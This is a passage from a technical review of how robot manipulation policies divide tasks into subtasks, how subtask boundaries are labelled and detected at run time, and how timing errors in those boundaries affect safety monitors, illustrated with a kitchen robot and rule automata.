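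Models that label recordings usually process only a fraction of the frames. The automatic labels in *PDRVLA* come from 78 million sampled frames, 4.4% of the frames in the labelled data. For its real-robot recordings, *ActMem* (2026), a robot memory system, used one frame a second and at most 12 per recording, followed by manual spot checks. To cover the 40-second kitchen run, twelve frames would have to be more than three seconds apart. Every frame in the run would have a label, but the sampled frames might not show exactly where the label should change.

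Other pipelines use additional evidence to locate boundaries. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) proposes boundary times from changes in action and state, examines the images near each one, and then checks the order of the subtasks. It sends unresolved cases to a person. *Cortex* (2026) starts from an ordered list of subtask names and searches for the best set of cuts that keeps this order. This avoids marking boundaries by hand, but a person or another system still has to supply the correct list.

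### The labelling pipeline in CycleVLA

CycleVLA combines a language model with the gripper signal. Ma and colleagues needed the boundaries to train a VLA to output a stop signal at the end of each subtask. For their simulated demonstrations, the pipeline works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the task instruction and proposes a short list of subtasks. Each must begin with "move", "rotate", "open" or "close" the gripper.
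2. A program compares the robot's state across a window of four steps and describes the motion in words, such as "move forward" or "rotate clockwise".
3. The program also labels the gripper at each step as closing, opening or idle. It does this with three slightly different thresholds, averages the results and rounds. It then removes short idle gaps in the middle of an opening or closing movement.
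4. If the number of gripper segments equals the number of proposed subtasks, the program pairs them in order and takes the boundaries from the gripper.
5. If the numbers differ, GPT-4.1 receives the written motion descriptions and places the boundaries itself. It must assign every step to exactly one subtask.

For the kitchen run, the model might propose "move, close, move, open" for the chicken and the same four subtasks for the bowl, making eight in total. The gripper signal would also have eight segments, so the program could pair them directly with the subtasks. If the model added "rotate the gripper to line up with the bowl", there would be nine subtasks but still eight segments. A fumbled grasp would also cause a mismatch, by adding segments.

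The model places boundaries less precisely in step 5 because it has no images and, for recordings longer than 100 steps, receives at most 100 evenly spaced motion descriptions. For the 2,000-step kitchen run, it would receive every 20th description, so it could place a boundary only to the nearest 0.4 seconds, approximately. Equal numbers of proposed subtasks and gripper movements also don't guarantee that they are paired correctly, since an extra subtask and an unexpected gripper movement could offset each other in the count and shift the pairing.

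Ma and colleagues tested the labels on 40 demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Five people inspected the boundaries and moved them where necessary.

| LIBERO task set | Mean correction | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 4.2 steps | 3.9% |
| Object | 3.5 steps | 2.5% |
| Goal | 8.0 steps | 5.8% |
| Long | 7.2 steps | 3.0% |
| Average | 5.7 steps | 3.8% |

Results were worst on the Goal tasks, which Ma and colleagues attribute to more rotation and less distinct gripper changes. The percentages seem too small. The paper describes them as relative to the length of a subtask, but the average error of 5.7 steps is 3.8% of 150 steps, about the length of a whole demonstration. Feng and colleagues list 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations averaging 162 steps. If such a demonstration had four equal subtasks, the error would be about 14% of a subtask. The evaluators also started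 from the model's boundaries, so they may have accepted some that they would have placed elsewhere on an unmarked recording.

### Measures of segmentation quality

*Temporal Action Segmentation* (Ding, Sener and Yao, 2022), a survey of methods for dividing videos into actions, defines three common measures. *Spectral Scalpel* (2026) still describes them as standard practice.

**Frame accuracy** is the share of frames with the correct label.

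**The edit score** compares the order of the segments and ignores their lengths. If $e$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the predicted list of segments into the true one, and the lists have $n$ and $m$ entries, the score is

$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{e}{\max(n,m)}\right)$$

**Overlap F1** checks each predicted segment against a true segment with the same label. Their intersection over union (IoU) is the time they share divided by the time that at least one of them covers. For F1@50, a predicted segment counts as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5, and only one prediction can count for each true segment. Precision is the share of predicted segments that are correct, and recall is the share of true segments that the method found. The score is

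$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

usually multiplied by 100.

Suppose a labeller puts the kitchen run's first boundary at step 525 instead of 500. This mislabels 25 of the 2,000 steps, so frame accuracy is 98.75%. The four segments are in the right order, so the edit score is 100. The first segment has an IoU of $500/525 = 0.95$, the second has $475/500 = 0.95$, and the other two have 1, so F1@50 is also 100.

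If the chicken slips out of the gripper at step 510, between the board and the pan, R3 should count this as a violation. But with the late boundary, `placing` is still false at that step, so the rule doesn't apply and the check misses the drop. The table compares this labelling with two others.

| Labelling error | Frame accuracy | Edit score | F1@50 | Does R3 catch the drop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
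| Boundary at 500 placed at 525 | 98.75% | 100 | 100 | No |
| Boundary at 1,000 placed at 1,025 | 98.75% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Steps 100–149 wrongly labelled "place the chicken" | 97.5% | 66.7 | 80 | Yes |

A monitor using the labelling with the worst scores would catch the drop, because that labelling's error falls where the gripper is empty. The first two labellings have identical scores, but only one would let the monitor catch the drop. Frame accuracy weights every step equally, while R3 depends on the label only at the steps where the robot could drop the chicken.

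*SAR-RARP50* (2024), a contest on videos of robot-assisted surgery, used overlap F1 partly because its tolerance allows for noise in the human labels near boundaries. That tolerance is sensible for ranking methods, but *Boundary-Centric Clip-Budgeted Active Learning for Temporal Action Segmentation* (2026) reports that most segmentation errors occur around those same transitions. For R3, a developer should also report how many steps early or late each start of `placing` is, because a late start can hide a drop and an early one can produce a false alarm when the chicken slips harmlessly back onto the board.

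### Measured accuracy and disagreement between people

Automatic boundaries are often off by more than half a second, the length of the 25 steps in the example. In an audit of *SuperSuit*, 327 of 400 proposed boundaries (81.8%) were within one second of the corrected time. The audit did not count missed or extra boundaries. Each recording had four boundaries, so if errors were independent, all four would be within one second in about 45% of recordings.

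Feng and colleagues applied a stricter test to 92,465 of their recordings. A recording passed only if every description was correct and every boundary was within one second. Only 49.44% passed, and the rate was 33.44% in DROID, a large collection of real-robot recordings. For the last stage of training, they used about 15,000 recordings that people had selected for accurate boundaries.

Feng and colleagues also compared models on a test that counts a boundary as correct if it is within 5% of the recording's length from the labelled one, which would be 100 steps in the kitchen run. On recordings from the same datasets as their model's training data, their model had a boundary F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both much larger models. Their model may have scored higher partly because it had learned the test's labelling conventions, and newer general models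 may do better than the ones they tried.

People also disagree, and how much varies widely. In *ENIGMA-360* (2026), a set of industrial work videos, independent annotators had a mean IoU of 0.90, compared with a typical 0.60 to 0.75 in ordinary action datasets. Much of the remaining disagreement was about when an action ends, for example while a hand slowly draws back after tightening a screw. *RoboGaze* (2026) involves a similar problem, marking when failures start and end in robot videos. Two annotators marked each of 914 videos, and their mean IoU was 0.61, falling to 0.50 for videos longer than 80 seconds.

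These numbers are easier to judge as time shifts. If two people mark the same 10-second subtask and one places it $d$ seconds later than the other, the IoU is $(10-d)/(10+d)$. An IoU of 0.61 means a shift of 2.4 seconds, or about 120 control steps. Even an IoU of 0.90 means a shift of about 26 steps, slightly more than the error that hid the falling chicken.

The reference labels can hide this disagreement. For *HD-EPIC* (2025), a set of kitchen videos, at least three people marked each action. The researchers kept the marks that agreed best with the others and sometimes merged the best two, requiring agreement of at least 0.3. The final labels give one start and one end for each action but don't show how much the marks varied.

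### Are boundaries facts or choices?

Some events in a recording, such as a gripper touching an object, have a fairly exact time. For *RoboInF* (2026), a test of how faithfully robots follow instructions, one annotator marked contacts between objects twice, at least a day apart. The two sets of marks differed by an average of 0.052 seconds, less than three control steps on the kitchen robot.

Schemes for dividing a movement into subtasks differ on whether contact with an object ends a subtask. *Innata-0* (2026) groups reaching for an object, grasping it and lifting it into one subtask, and placing and releasing it into the next.

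| Labelling scheme | Subtasks from the board to the pan |
|---|---|
| *From Foundation to Application* (2026), on VLA training | 1: grasp, carry and release together |
| *Innata-0* | 2: pick up, place |
| Ma and colleagues | 4: move, close, move, open |
| Hugging Face | 5: approach, grasp, lift, move, release |

All four divisions are reasonable, and Feng and colleagues accept that one task can have several valid divisions. But the meaning of R3 depends on which division is used. With a single subtask, the rule would have to cover the whole movement, including a harmless slip over the board. With five, someone might take `placing` to mean only "release", and the rule would then not cover a drop on the way to the pan.

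Labeling methods treat retries differently. *Innata-0* keeps failed attempts and the final success in one subtask, while Feng and colleagues told their model to record only the final success. If a robot placing chicken in a pan dropped it on the stove, then picked it up and got it into the pan, their instructions could leave the drop outside the "place" label.

People share some sense of where events begin. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a person divided the same myths into events several times. Between 47 and 78% of the boundaries from one attempt exactly matched those from another, far more than expected by chance, but the names of the events were much less stable. The myths were written stories, so these figures may not apply to robots. R3 requires the right name as well as the right time.

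### Cuts made for learning

Many researchers choose boundaries because they help a robot learn, which is a sensible aim but a different one from safety. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RDD*, cut demonstrations into pieces that resemble what the low-level policy has already practised. Their method chooses the division that maximises

$$\sum_j |I_j|\;\mathrm{sim}(I_j,\tilde I_j)$$

where $|I_j|$ is the length of piece $j$ and $\tilde I_j$ is the most similar piece in the policy's training data. Similarity depends on the first image, the last image and the length. If the policy had practised picking up food and moving it halfway to a pan as one skill, the method could put the boundary in mid-air.

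Subtask boundaries can easily be moved. *KeyMemVLA* (2026), a robot memory system, required certain important images to fall at the ends of subtasks. Where an existing benchmark had them in the middle, the system's developers moved the boundaries instead of choosing different images.

Researchers often judge subtask boundaries by whether they improve the robot's performance. In a simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues' boundaries raised success on new sequences of subtasks from 3.5% to 18.8% with one set of visual features, but made little difference on familiar sequences. This is good evidence that the boundaries helped the policy generalise, but it doesn't show that they mark where a safety rule starts or stops applying.

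In the kitchen run, the restriction in R2 begins when the gripper touches the chicken at step 400, in the middle of the first subtask. It ends with a wash, which is not in the list of subtasks. A monitor should therefore use contacts and other predicates, where it can, to detect when a restriction begins and ends. Even R3 could replace `placing` with a predicate for whether the chicken is away from the board, though errors in estimating the chicken's position would then matter more.

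Willibald and Lee's method comes closer to what a monitor needs, because it learns the normal forces and distances for each skill and later uses them to detect unusual behaviour. But it learns them from the demonstrations, so if every demonstrator had carried the chicken over the lit burner, the method would treat that path as normal.

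## How does a running robot decide that a subtask has ended?

A running robot has only the run so far to go on, whereas someone labelling a recording can watch all of it before placing a boundary. The robot must repeatedly use its termination condition to decide whether to continue the subtask or end it. On the kitchen robot, this decision also sets the value of `placing`, and therefore the steps at which R3 applies.

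Designers use five main termination conditions.

| Termination condition | The subtask ends when | On the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | A set time has passed | 8 seconds are up, wherever the chicken is |
| Predicted duration | The time that the VLM estimated in advance has passed | The VLM's estimate of 9 seconds for placing the chicken runs out |
| Success detector | A model judges that the robot has done what the instruction asked | The chicken touches the pan and not the gripper |
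| Learned stop or progress signal | The output of a trained network crosses a threshold | Estimated progress passes 0.9 |
| Ranking | "Stop" scores higher than every length of further movement | "Stop" beats moving for 1 to 50 more steps |

### Timers, predicted durations and success detectors

Hu and colleagues compared the first three conditions in their Google DeepMind study. Their success detector was a VLM that received camera images, the instruction and a scene description, and returned "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Under the example criteria in its prompt, a picked-up object had to touch the gripper and not the table, and an object put in a container had to touch the container and not the gripper.

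| Termination condition | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration predicted by the VLM | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Fixed timer of 8 seconds | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |

The condition made little difference on short tasks, which need few changes of instruction. On long tasks the predicted duration did worst, probably because the VLA's movements vary from one attempt to the next. A grasp might take four seconds if it works the first time and nine if the robot fumbles, but the VLM has to estimate the duration beforehand.

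The detector's lead over the timer on long tasks is less certain than it looks in the table. In a separate experiment on memory, the paper lists 58.2% for what appears to be the same timer setup, which would put the timer slightly ahead. The paper gives no conflicting figure for the detector's eight-point lead on indirect instructions.

The detector also relied on the simulator's exact contact information. Hu and colleagues used a version without this information on the real robot, but only as one part of their best system, so that version's contribution is unknown.

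The study recommends that designers who prefer a timer set it to 4 to 8 seconds, which is 200 to 400 steps on the kitchen robot. With a longer timer, a robot that finishes early has to wait for the next instruction. Each trial lasted at most two minutes, so a 20-second timer would allow only six instructions. Shorter timers generally raised success but required more calls to the VLM.

Hu and colleagues then deliberately corrupted 10, 30 or 50% of the detector's answers. At 10%, success did not fall, and even rose slightly. At higher rates, false positives (reports that an unfinished subtask was complete) reduced success much more than false negatives did, probably because they led the VLM to move on to a new instruction too early.

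The test may understate the harm of false negatives. Answers were corrupted independently, so a detector that missed a completion on half of its checks would miss it five times in a row only 3% of the time. Real errors tend to persist, as Hu and colleagues point out. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the pan, the detector could give the same wrong answer until the arm moves.

### Learned stop and progress signals

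A designer can avoid repeated calls to a VLM by adding a small output, or head, to the policy. *SeqVLA* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2025) adds one to $\pi_0$. Each time the policy produces an action chunk, the head gives the probability that the robot should continue the current subtask. When this probability falls below 0.2, the robot stops, returns to its home position and receives the next instruction.

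The researchers chose a threshold of 0.2 by trial. At 0.1 the robot rarely stopped, and at higher thresholds it often stopped too soon and its behaviour fluctuated. On the kitchen robot, a low threshold would tend to make `placing` change late, and a high one early. Either error can make R3 miss a drop, so a threshold that works well for finishing tasks still needs a separate safety test.

The training labels matter as much as the threshold. Yang and colleagues counted a subtask as finished only when the object was in the container and the gripper was fully open and clear of it. If the head learned this definition well, `placing` would stay true until after the release, which is the moment R3 is about.

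Other systems allow the signal to come earlier. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network to sort progress into 11 equal stages and ended the subtask when the network predicted the last one. In a kitchen subtask of 500 steps, the last stage covers about 45 steps, so a prediction could match the training labels and still come nearly a second before the end. If a demonstration ended just after the release, the signal could come before the release.

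Wen and colleagues also measured how the number of input images affects timing, using 500 cases for each setting. The network switched on time in 77.0% of cases with one image and in 96.6% with six recent images. The kitchen run has three boundaries between subtasks. If errors were independent, the network would make all three switches on time in 46% of runs with one image and 90% with six.

Most systems wait for more than one positive output before they change subtask, but their rules differ:

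- *GraphPoint* (2026) needs estimated progress above 0.9 in two consecutive calls to the policy.
- *FurnitureVLA* (2026) accepts two high readings in a row, or a new high reading if an earlier one came at least three readings before.
- Mem-0, a robot policy in *RMBench* (2026), needs eight positive outputs since the subtask began, and they don't have to be consecutive.

A count that never goes down is risky in a long subtask. Suppose a classifier like Mem-0's ran at every control step of the kitchen robot and gave a false positive 2% of the time. The count would reach eight after 400 steps on average, 100 steps before the subtask was due to end. Requiring consecutive positives would prevent this if the errors were independent, but it would help less if a poor camera view caused many errors in a row.

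### Ranking "stop" against further movement

A stop head usually works without knowing what the robot is about to do. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SparkVLA*, argue that this is a mistake, because the right time to stop depends on the planned movement and the right length of movement depends on where the subtask ends. Their system makes both choices at once:

1. The low-level policy proposes a chunk of 50 actions.
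2. A selector scores 51 candidates, which are "stop" and the first 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 50 actions of the chunk.
3. If a length wins, the robot executes that many actions, takes new images and returns to step 1.
4. If "stop" wins and a short confirmation agrees, the high-level policy writes the next subtask.

This removes the need for a stopping threshold. To train the selector, Lei and colleagues gave each candidate a priority based on where the subtask really ended. If the end is 12 actions away, executing exactly 12 has priority 100, executing 13 has 99, and executing all 50 has 62. Executing 11 has priority 11, and "stop" has 0. Training therefore ranks overshooting by 38 actions above ending one action short. This makes early boundaries less likely but causes some late ones.

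Lei and colleagues compared the joint choice with a separate stop head on RoboCerebra, a set of simulated tasks that average 9.1 subtasks and 2,972 steps. They kept the rest of the system the same. The joint choice raised agreement with the labelled boundaries from 80.4 to 96.7% and task success from 42.5 to 47.1%. This is good evidence that information about the planned movement improves the timing of boundaries.

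The selector runs only between movements. Running it at every step lowered its accuracy to 93.1%, and Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to motion blur in the images. While the robot is executing the chosen actions, neither the selector nor the high-level policy can interrupt it. On the kitchen robot, 50 actions take one second, so a safety monitor would need its own way to stop the arm.

### Requests that need confirmation

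*KeyMemVLA* notes that estimating the current stage of a task is different from establishing that an operation has finished. Some systems therefore use a fast signal to request a change of subtask and a slower model to confirm it. In Ma and colleagues' CycleVLA, for example, a VLM responds to a progress signal by choosing whether the robot moves on or goes back.

In *Reasoning on Call* (Cen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a small network estimates progress and requests changes of subtask. A large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then checks whether the robot has completed the subtask. The system updates its memory and changes the instruction only after the large model approves both the result and the next step. If the small network on a kitchen robot requested a change at step 850, the large model could detect that the chicken had not reached the pan and reject the request, so `placing` would stay true.

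The large model also intervenes when estimated progress falls, swings back and forth, or hardly changes over 64 steps. It reviews planned actions just before the gripper closes on an object or releases one. The review before release is well timed for R3, because the chicken is still in the gripper.

On nine simulated tasks that require memory, the system succeeded in 99.6% of trials, compared with 75.6% for the better of two systems that called a large model more often. It also used 65% fewer tokens than that system. The systems also differed in their models and low-level policies, so these results don't isolate the effect of confirmation.

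### Commitment to a subtask in SurgeCount

Surgical teams count sponges before closing a wound so that none stays inside the patient. In *SurgeCount*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a robot with two small arms for a tabletop version of this job. The robot has to separate three overlapping sponges, stained with red ink, on a tray and place one in each of three numbered slots, in order. Each sponge has a blue thread that the right arm can grasp. If other sponges cover the thread, the left arm first lifts an edge to expose it.

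The robot works in a loop:

1. A VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chooses one of eleven learned skills or one of two fixed commands, which are to return the right arm to rest and to wait.
2. A version of $\pi_0$ carries out the skill. At each control step, an added stop head estimates whether the skill is finished.
3. After ten consecutive positive steps, the arms freeze.
4. The VLM receives new images, a short record of the state and its own earlier decisions. It checks the result against a written protocol and chooses the next skill, while the arms wait an average of 8.85 seconds for its answer.
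5. If the check fails, the VLM chooses skills that release the sponge and return the arm, and the robot tries again.

The stop head needed no extra labelling because the operators had already tagged each skill while recording the demonstrations. The researchers marked the last ten frames of each skill as "stop", which is the final second at the policy's rate of 10 frames a second.

Kim and colleagues compared SurgeCount with four end-to-end policies trained on the same demonstrations. Each system had 20 trials, using the same 20 starting layouts. The researchers also tested SurgeCount with a minimal prompt, which kept the list of skills, the goal and basic advice on order and retries but left out the detailed rules for checking and recovery.

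| System | Slots filled correctly | Procedures completed |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 7 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| SmolVLA | 12 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 15 of 60 | 2 of 20 |
| $\pi_0$ | 27 of 60 | 3 of 20 |
| SurgeCount, minimal prompt | 29 of 60 | 5 of 20 |
| SurgeCount, full protocol | 47 of 60 | 12 of 20 |

The full system's lead over $\pi_0$ is unlikely to be due to chance on either measure. Its lead over the minimal prompt is clear for slots but less certain for completed procedures ($p \approx 0.07$).

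The robot relied on retries because its grasps often failed. It caught a visible thread in 53.6% of attempts and a thread exposed by the left arm in 32.7%. The VLM usually detected a failed grasp at the subtask boundary, and the robot made an average of 4.3 retries per trial. After separating a sponge, the robot placed it successfully in all 50 attempts.

Kim and colleagues attribute part of the result to the robot's commitment to each skill until the stop head ends it. By contrast, $\pi_{0.5}$ predicts its subtask again before every action chunk. Its prediction changed an average of 18.2 times per trial, most often around when the left arm had lifted a sponge and the right arm should have grasped the thread.

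The experiment does not isolate the effect of commitment, as the paper acknowledges. SurgeCount also has a VLM, a written protocol, checks and retries, which the end-to-end policies lack. With the minimal prompt, SurgeCount kept the stop head and the commitment but filled only two more slots than $\pi_0$, which has no subtasks. Most of the improvement over $\pi_0$ appeared only with the full protocol, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the protocol's rules on order, checking and recovery. A direct test of commitment would keep everything else in SurgeCount the same but let the VLM choose a skill again at every chunk.

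The VLM also judged boundaries more accurately with the full protocol, misreading a completed skill in 8 of 481 cases (1.7%), compared with 10.6% with the minimal prompt. Even a well-timed check covers only what its criteria mention. Three times the robot lifted more than one sponge, which made the count wrong. The written check for a direct grasp accepts a grasp that holds extra fabric along with the blue thread, and that fabric could belong to a second sponge.

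### Early, late and flickering boundaries

*ProLoop* (2026), a system for planning robot tasks, classifies mistimed subtask changes as premature (before the subtask is complete), delayed (at a step after completion), or missed (never made). In its tests, 98.66% of changes were on time and the rest were delayed. The subtask label can also flicker, switching back and forth although the robot's real task has not changed.

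The kitchen robot can make all of these errors. In the first four rows of the table, the chicken leaves the gripper at the step given.

| Boundary error | What happens in the kitchen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Grasp" ends early, at step 440 instead of 500 | The chicken slips back onto the board at step 450 | R3 gives a false alarm |
| "Grasp" ends late, at step 525 | The chicken falls between the board and the pan at step 510 | R3 misses the drop |
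| "Place" ends early, at step 850 instead of 1,000 | The chicken falls short of the pan at step 860 | R3 misses the drop |
| The label flickers back to "grasp" from step 700 to 724 | The chicken falls at step 710 | R3 misses the drop |
| The label flickers to "set the bowl down" from step 1,100 to 1,124 | The unwashed gripper touches the bowl at step 1,350 | A monitor with a short memory misses the breach of R2 |

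A boundary can come late even when the stop head is right. Suppose the kitchen robot needs ten positive steps to end a subtask, as SurgeCount does, and changes its instruction only between chunks of 25 steps. The robot finishes grasping at step 500, just as a new chunk begins, and the head is positive from then on. The tenth positive step is 509, but the chunk runs until step 524, so `placing` becomes true at step 525. This 25-step delay is enough to hide the drop at step 510.

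An early boundary can cause an accident as well as hide one. In *GraphPoint*, the robot opens and lifts its gripper at every change of subtask. If the kitchen robot did the same after a false boundary at step 850, it would drop the chicken short of the pan, just after R3 had stopped applying. Even with correct boundaries, this design would not suit the kitchen's subtasks, because "grasp the raw chicken" ends with the chicken in the gripper.

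When the "place" subtask ends late, R3's answer is usually still right because the chicken is already in the pan. But the robot may keep following the finished instruction and reach for the chicken again.

Flickering can make a monitor discard events too early if it uses boundaries to choose which events to keep. Suppose a monitor for R2 keeps events from the current subtask and the one before. In a normal run this is just enough, because when the gripper touches the bowl at step 1,350, the record still includes the contact with the chicken from the second subtask. But the flicker at step 1,100 adds two false boundaries. By step 1,125, the monitor counts the brief false subtask as the previous one and has discarded the contact with the chicken.

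Commitment prevents this flicker but makes a wrong choice last longer. A robot whose high-level policy regenerates the subtask at every inference step, such as the one built by Cai and colleagues, can correct a mistake at the next step. SurgeCount, by contrast, keeps a wrong skill until the stop head ends it or a one-minute limit runs out. As a compromise, *Grana* (2026) changes the subtask only after several consecutive estimates agree. It also treats a skipped subtask as a sign of trouble, so a jump from "grasp the raw chicken" straight to "grasp a clean bowl" would start a corrective planner.

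Task success is a poor guide to these errors. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, ran pairs of subtasks with boundaries from a learned progress signal, and again with perfectly timed boundaries from the simulator. The best of their four policies completed both subtasks in order in 17.4% of 380 runs with the learned signal and 19.7% with perfect timing, a difference that chance could explain. But a robot can finish its task with every boundary half a second late, and R3 would then have been off for half a second while the robot carried the chicken. A developer who looked only at success rates would miss this and might conclude that better timing was not worth the effort.

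A monitor that only reports can correct some of this afterwards. Once it has confirmation that "grasp" ended at step 500, it can apply R3 to the 25 steps before the label changed. A monitor that intervenes has to act before that confirmation arrives, so it needs a rule that doesn't depend on the label being current.

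## How is a safety rule checked over a task with several subtasks?

The scope of a safety rule determines how much a monitor has to store from earlier steps. Some rules apply for the whole run, some only during one subtask, and some start in one subtask and end in another.

| Scope | Kitchen rule | What the monitor has to store |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | R1: stay out of the zone above a lit burner | Nothing |
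| One subtask | R3: while placing the chicken, let go only inside the pan | Whether, one step ago, the robot was placing the chicken and holding it outside the pan |
| Several subtasks | R2: after raw chicken, touch nothing clean before a wash | Whether the gripper has touched raw chicken since its last wash |

The three formulas differ in scope, meaning how far apart the relevant events can be, even though all of them begin with "always". R3 compares neighbouring steps. In the kitchen run, the gripper first touches the chicken 950 steps before it touches the bowl, and two subtask boundaries fall in between.

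Monitoring checks only the run in progress, while model checking examines every run that a model of the robot allows. In complex systems, the number of states grows too fast for model checking to examine them all. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes monitoring as a lighter method that scales better but gives weaker guarantees.

### A monitor automaton for R2

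A monitor could store the whole trace and evaluate R2 again at every step, but it doesn't need to. Touching raw chicken creates an obligation to touch nothing clean until a wash finishes. Touching it again creates the same obligation, so the monitor only has to store whether one is open. Three states are enough:

- **Clear:** no obligation is open.
- **Contaminated:** the gripper has touched raw chicken and has not been through a wash since.
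- **Violated:** the gripper touched something clean while contaminated.

The monitor starts in Clear and applies one row of this table at each step.

| Current state | Predicates at this step | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | `raw` false, or `washed` true | Clear |
| Clear | `raw` true, `clean` and `washed` false | Contaminated |
| Clear | `raw` and `clean` true, `washed` false | Violated |
| Contaminated | `washed` true | Clear |
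| Contaminated | `clean` and `washed` false | Contaminated |
| Contaminated | `clean` true, `washed` false | Violated |
| Violated | Any | Violated |

The formula treats the gripper as clean if a wash finishes at a step when the gripper is touching raw chicken. A designer can avoid this by making `washed` true only when the gripper is empty.

The monitors in *ManiGuard* also have a violated state that they never leave. Peng and colleagues point out that the states of the scene and the automaton together determine the safety verdict at each step, so the monitor needs no other history.

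### Resetting the monitor at a boundary

A developer might start a new monitor for each subtask, which is natural if the robot's software runs each subtask as a separate program. The table compares this approach with using one monitor that keeps its state for the whole run.

| Steps | Relevant predicates | State kept for the whole run | State reset at each boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–399 | none | Clear | Clear |
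| 400–900 | `raw` | Contaminated | Contaminated |
| 901–999 | none | Contaminated | Contaminated |
| 1,000–1,349 | none | Contaminated | Clear |
| 1,350 | `clean` | Violated | Clear |

The reset at step 1,000 erases the open obligation, so the monitor accepts the contact with the bowl. The reset at step 500 does no harm because the gripper is still touching the chicken, which immediately returns the monitor to Contaminated, so a developer who tested only the first two subtasks would miss the error.

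For R1, a reset erases only the record of past violations. For R3, a reset can make the monitor miss a violation, even though the rule applies to only one subtask. If the gripper holds the chicken outside the pan at step 999 and opens at step 1,000, a monitor that resets at step 1,000 has no record that the gripper was holding anything, so it misses the drop.

The end of a run is also a boundary. *ManiGuard* ignores a violation that is already present before the robot first touches a task object, which is fair in a test where each scene starts fresh. But a kitchen robot starts its next job with the gripper it used for the last one, so the monitor for R2 should keep its state between jobs, or the robot should wash the gripper.

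### Weak and strong "until" at the end of a run

R2 uses the weak "until", so the robot can handle the chicken and then stop without washing. The automaton for the strong "until" would have the same states and transitions. The two versions differ only on a run that ends in Contaminated, which satisfies the weak version and breaks the strong one.

During a run, a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether it can still change. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) builds automata that report whether a rule is satisfied or violated and whether that verdict is temporary or permanent.

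| State | R2 with weak "until" | R2 with strong "until" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily satisfied |
| Contaminated | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily violated |
| Violated | Permanently violated | Permanently violated |

Neither version of the rule is ever permanently satisfied, because the robot could always break it later by touching raw chicken again and then a bowl. The goal "eventually the bowl is on the table" is temporarily violated until the bowl gets there and permanently satisfied afterwards.

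A monitor that intervenes should respond differently to each of these verdicts. If it stopped the robot at every temporary violation of the strong version, it would do so at step 400, as soon as the gripper touched the chicken. It should stop the robot only when a violation is about to become permanent. Near the end of the run, it could respond to a temporary violation by prompting the robot to wash.

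De Giacomo and colleagues developed their method for business processes, where breaking a rule often creates a new duty. Their framework can express a rule that takes effect only when another is permanently violated. In the kitchen, if the robot violates R2, a second rule could require it to put the bowl with the dirty dishes.

### Predicates and rules in SafeManip

*SafeManip*, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in May 2026, applies this kind of monitor to robot policies in simulated kitchens and on simulated tabletops. At each 50-millisecond step, software reads contacts, positions, speeds and the state of doors and drawers from the simulator. It combines these readings with a database that lists properties such as "raw" and "fragile" for 262 kinds of object and fixture. One contamination rule therefore covers chicken, fish and anything else labeled "raw".

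The benchmark has ten rule templates in eight categories.

| Category | Rule | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Collision and contact | Make no unsafe contact | Whole run |
| Grasp stability | Keep a grasped object steady until its release | Grasp to release |
| Release stability | A released object must settle | Release until the object rests |
| Cross-contamination | After contact with raw food, touch nothing clean until sanitised | Contact to sanitising |
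| Action onset | Start a skill only when its preconditions hold | The moment the skill starts |
| Mechanism | If a door or drawer hits something, back off and return it to a safe position | Impact to recovery |
| Containment | Transferred food or liquid must end up in the right container | Transfer until it settles |
| Enclosure and access | Put nothing more into an occupied enclosure until it is empty | First item in until the enclosure is empty |
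| Enclosure and access | Reach inside only when the door or drawer is fully open | Each reach |
| Enclosure and access | When placing an object inside, let go only once it is fully in | Start of placing until the object is inside |

The periods when the rules apply start and end with events in the scene. None of the rules depends on the subtask label in the robot's software. The monitor detects even the start of a skill from movement, for example when the gripper is within 5 cm of an object and the distance between them has been shrinking for ten steps. The same monitor can therefore check a flat policy and one with explicit subtasks.

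The ten templates are simplified versions of the 20 rules that the monitor runs. Taken literally, the grasp template would be violated by a run that ended with the object still in the gripper, because it uses the strong "until". It could also count an object slipping out of the gripper as a release. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced it with two rules. The first uses a weak "until" and requires the object to move with the gripper for as long as the robot holds it. The second requires every hold to end in a proper release, which means that the gripper is opening or something already supports the object.

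This second rule, from *SafeManip*, would catch the fall that R3 missed when the label changed 25 steps late. The chicken fell between the board and the pan at step 510, and the rule would flag this because the gripper was closed and nothing supported the chicken. The rule would also allow a slip straight back onto the board.

Rules containing "eventually" need a time limit. Without one, a monitor would have to wait until the last step of the run to report that a released object had failed to settle. *SafeManip* sets the limit at five seconds.

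Some of the other settings are better suited to a test than to a real kitchen. For example, forbidden contact counts as a violation only if it lasts more than one second, which prevents false alarms from brief touches. A monitor that applied the same tolerance to R1 would miss a gripper that crossed the flame in a third of a second.

### Re-arming the monitor and counting violations

An automaton that cannot leave its violated state can report only one violation per run. To count repeated violations, Huang and colleagues pair each rule with a recovery condition. After a violation, the monitor measures how long the unsafe state lasts and returns the automaton to its starting state when the recovery condition becomes true. For example, if an object slips in the gripper, the monitor resets the automaton once the grip is steady or the robot is no longer holding the object.

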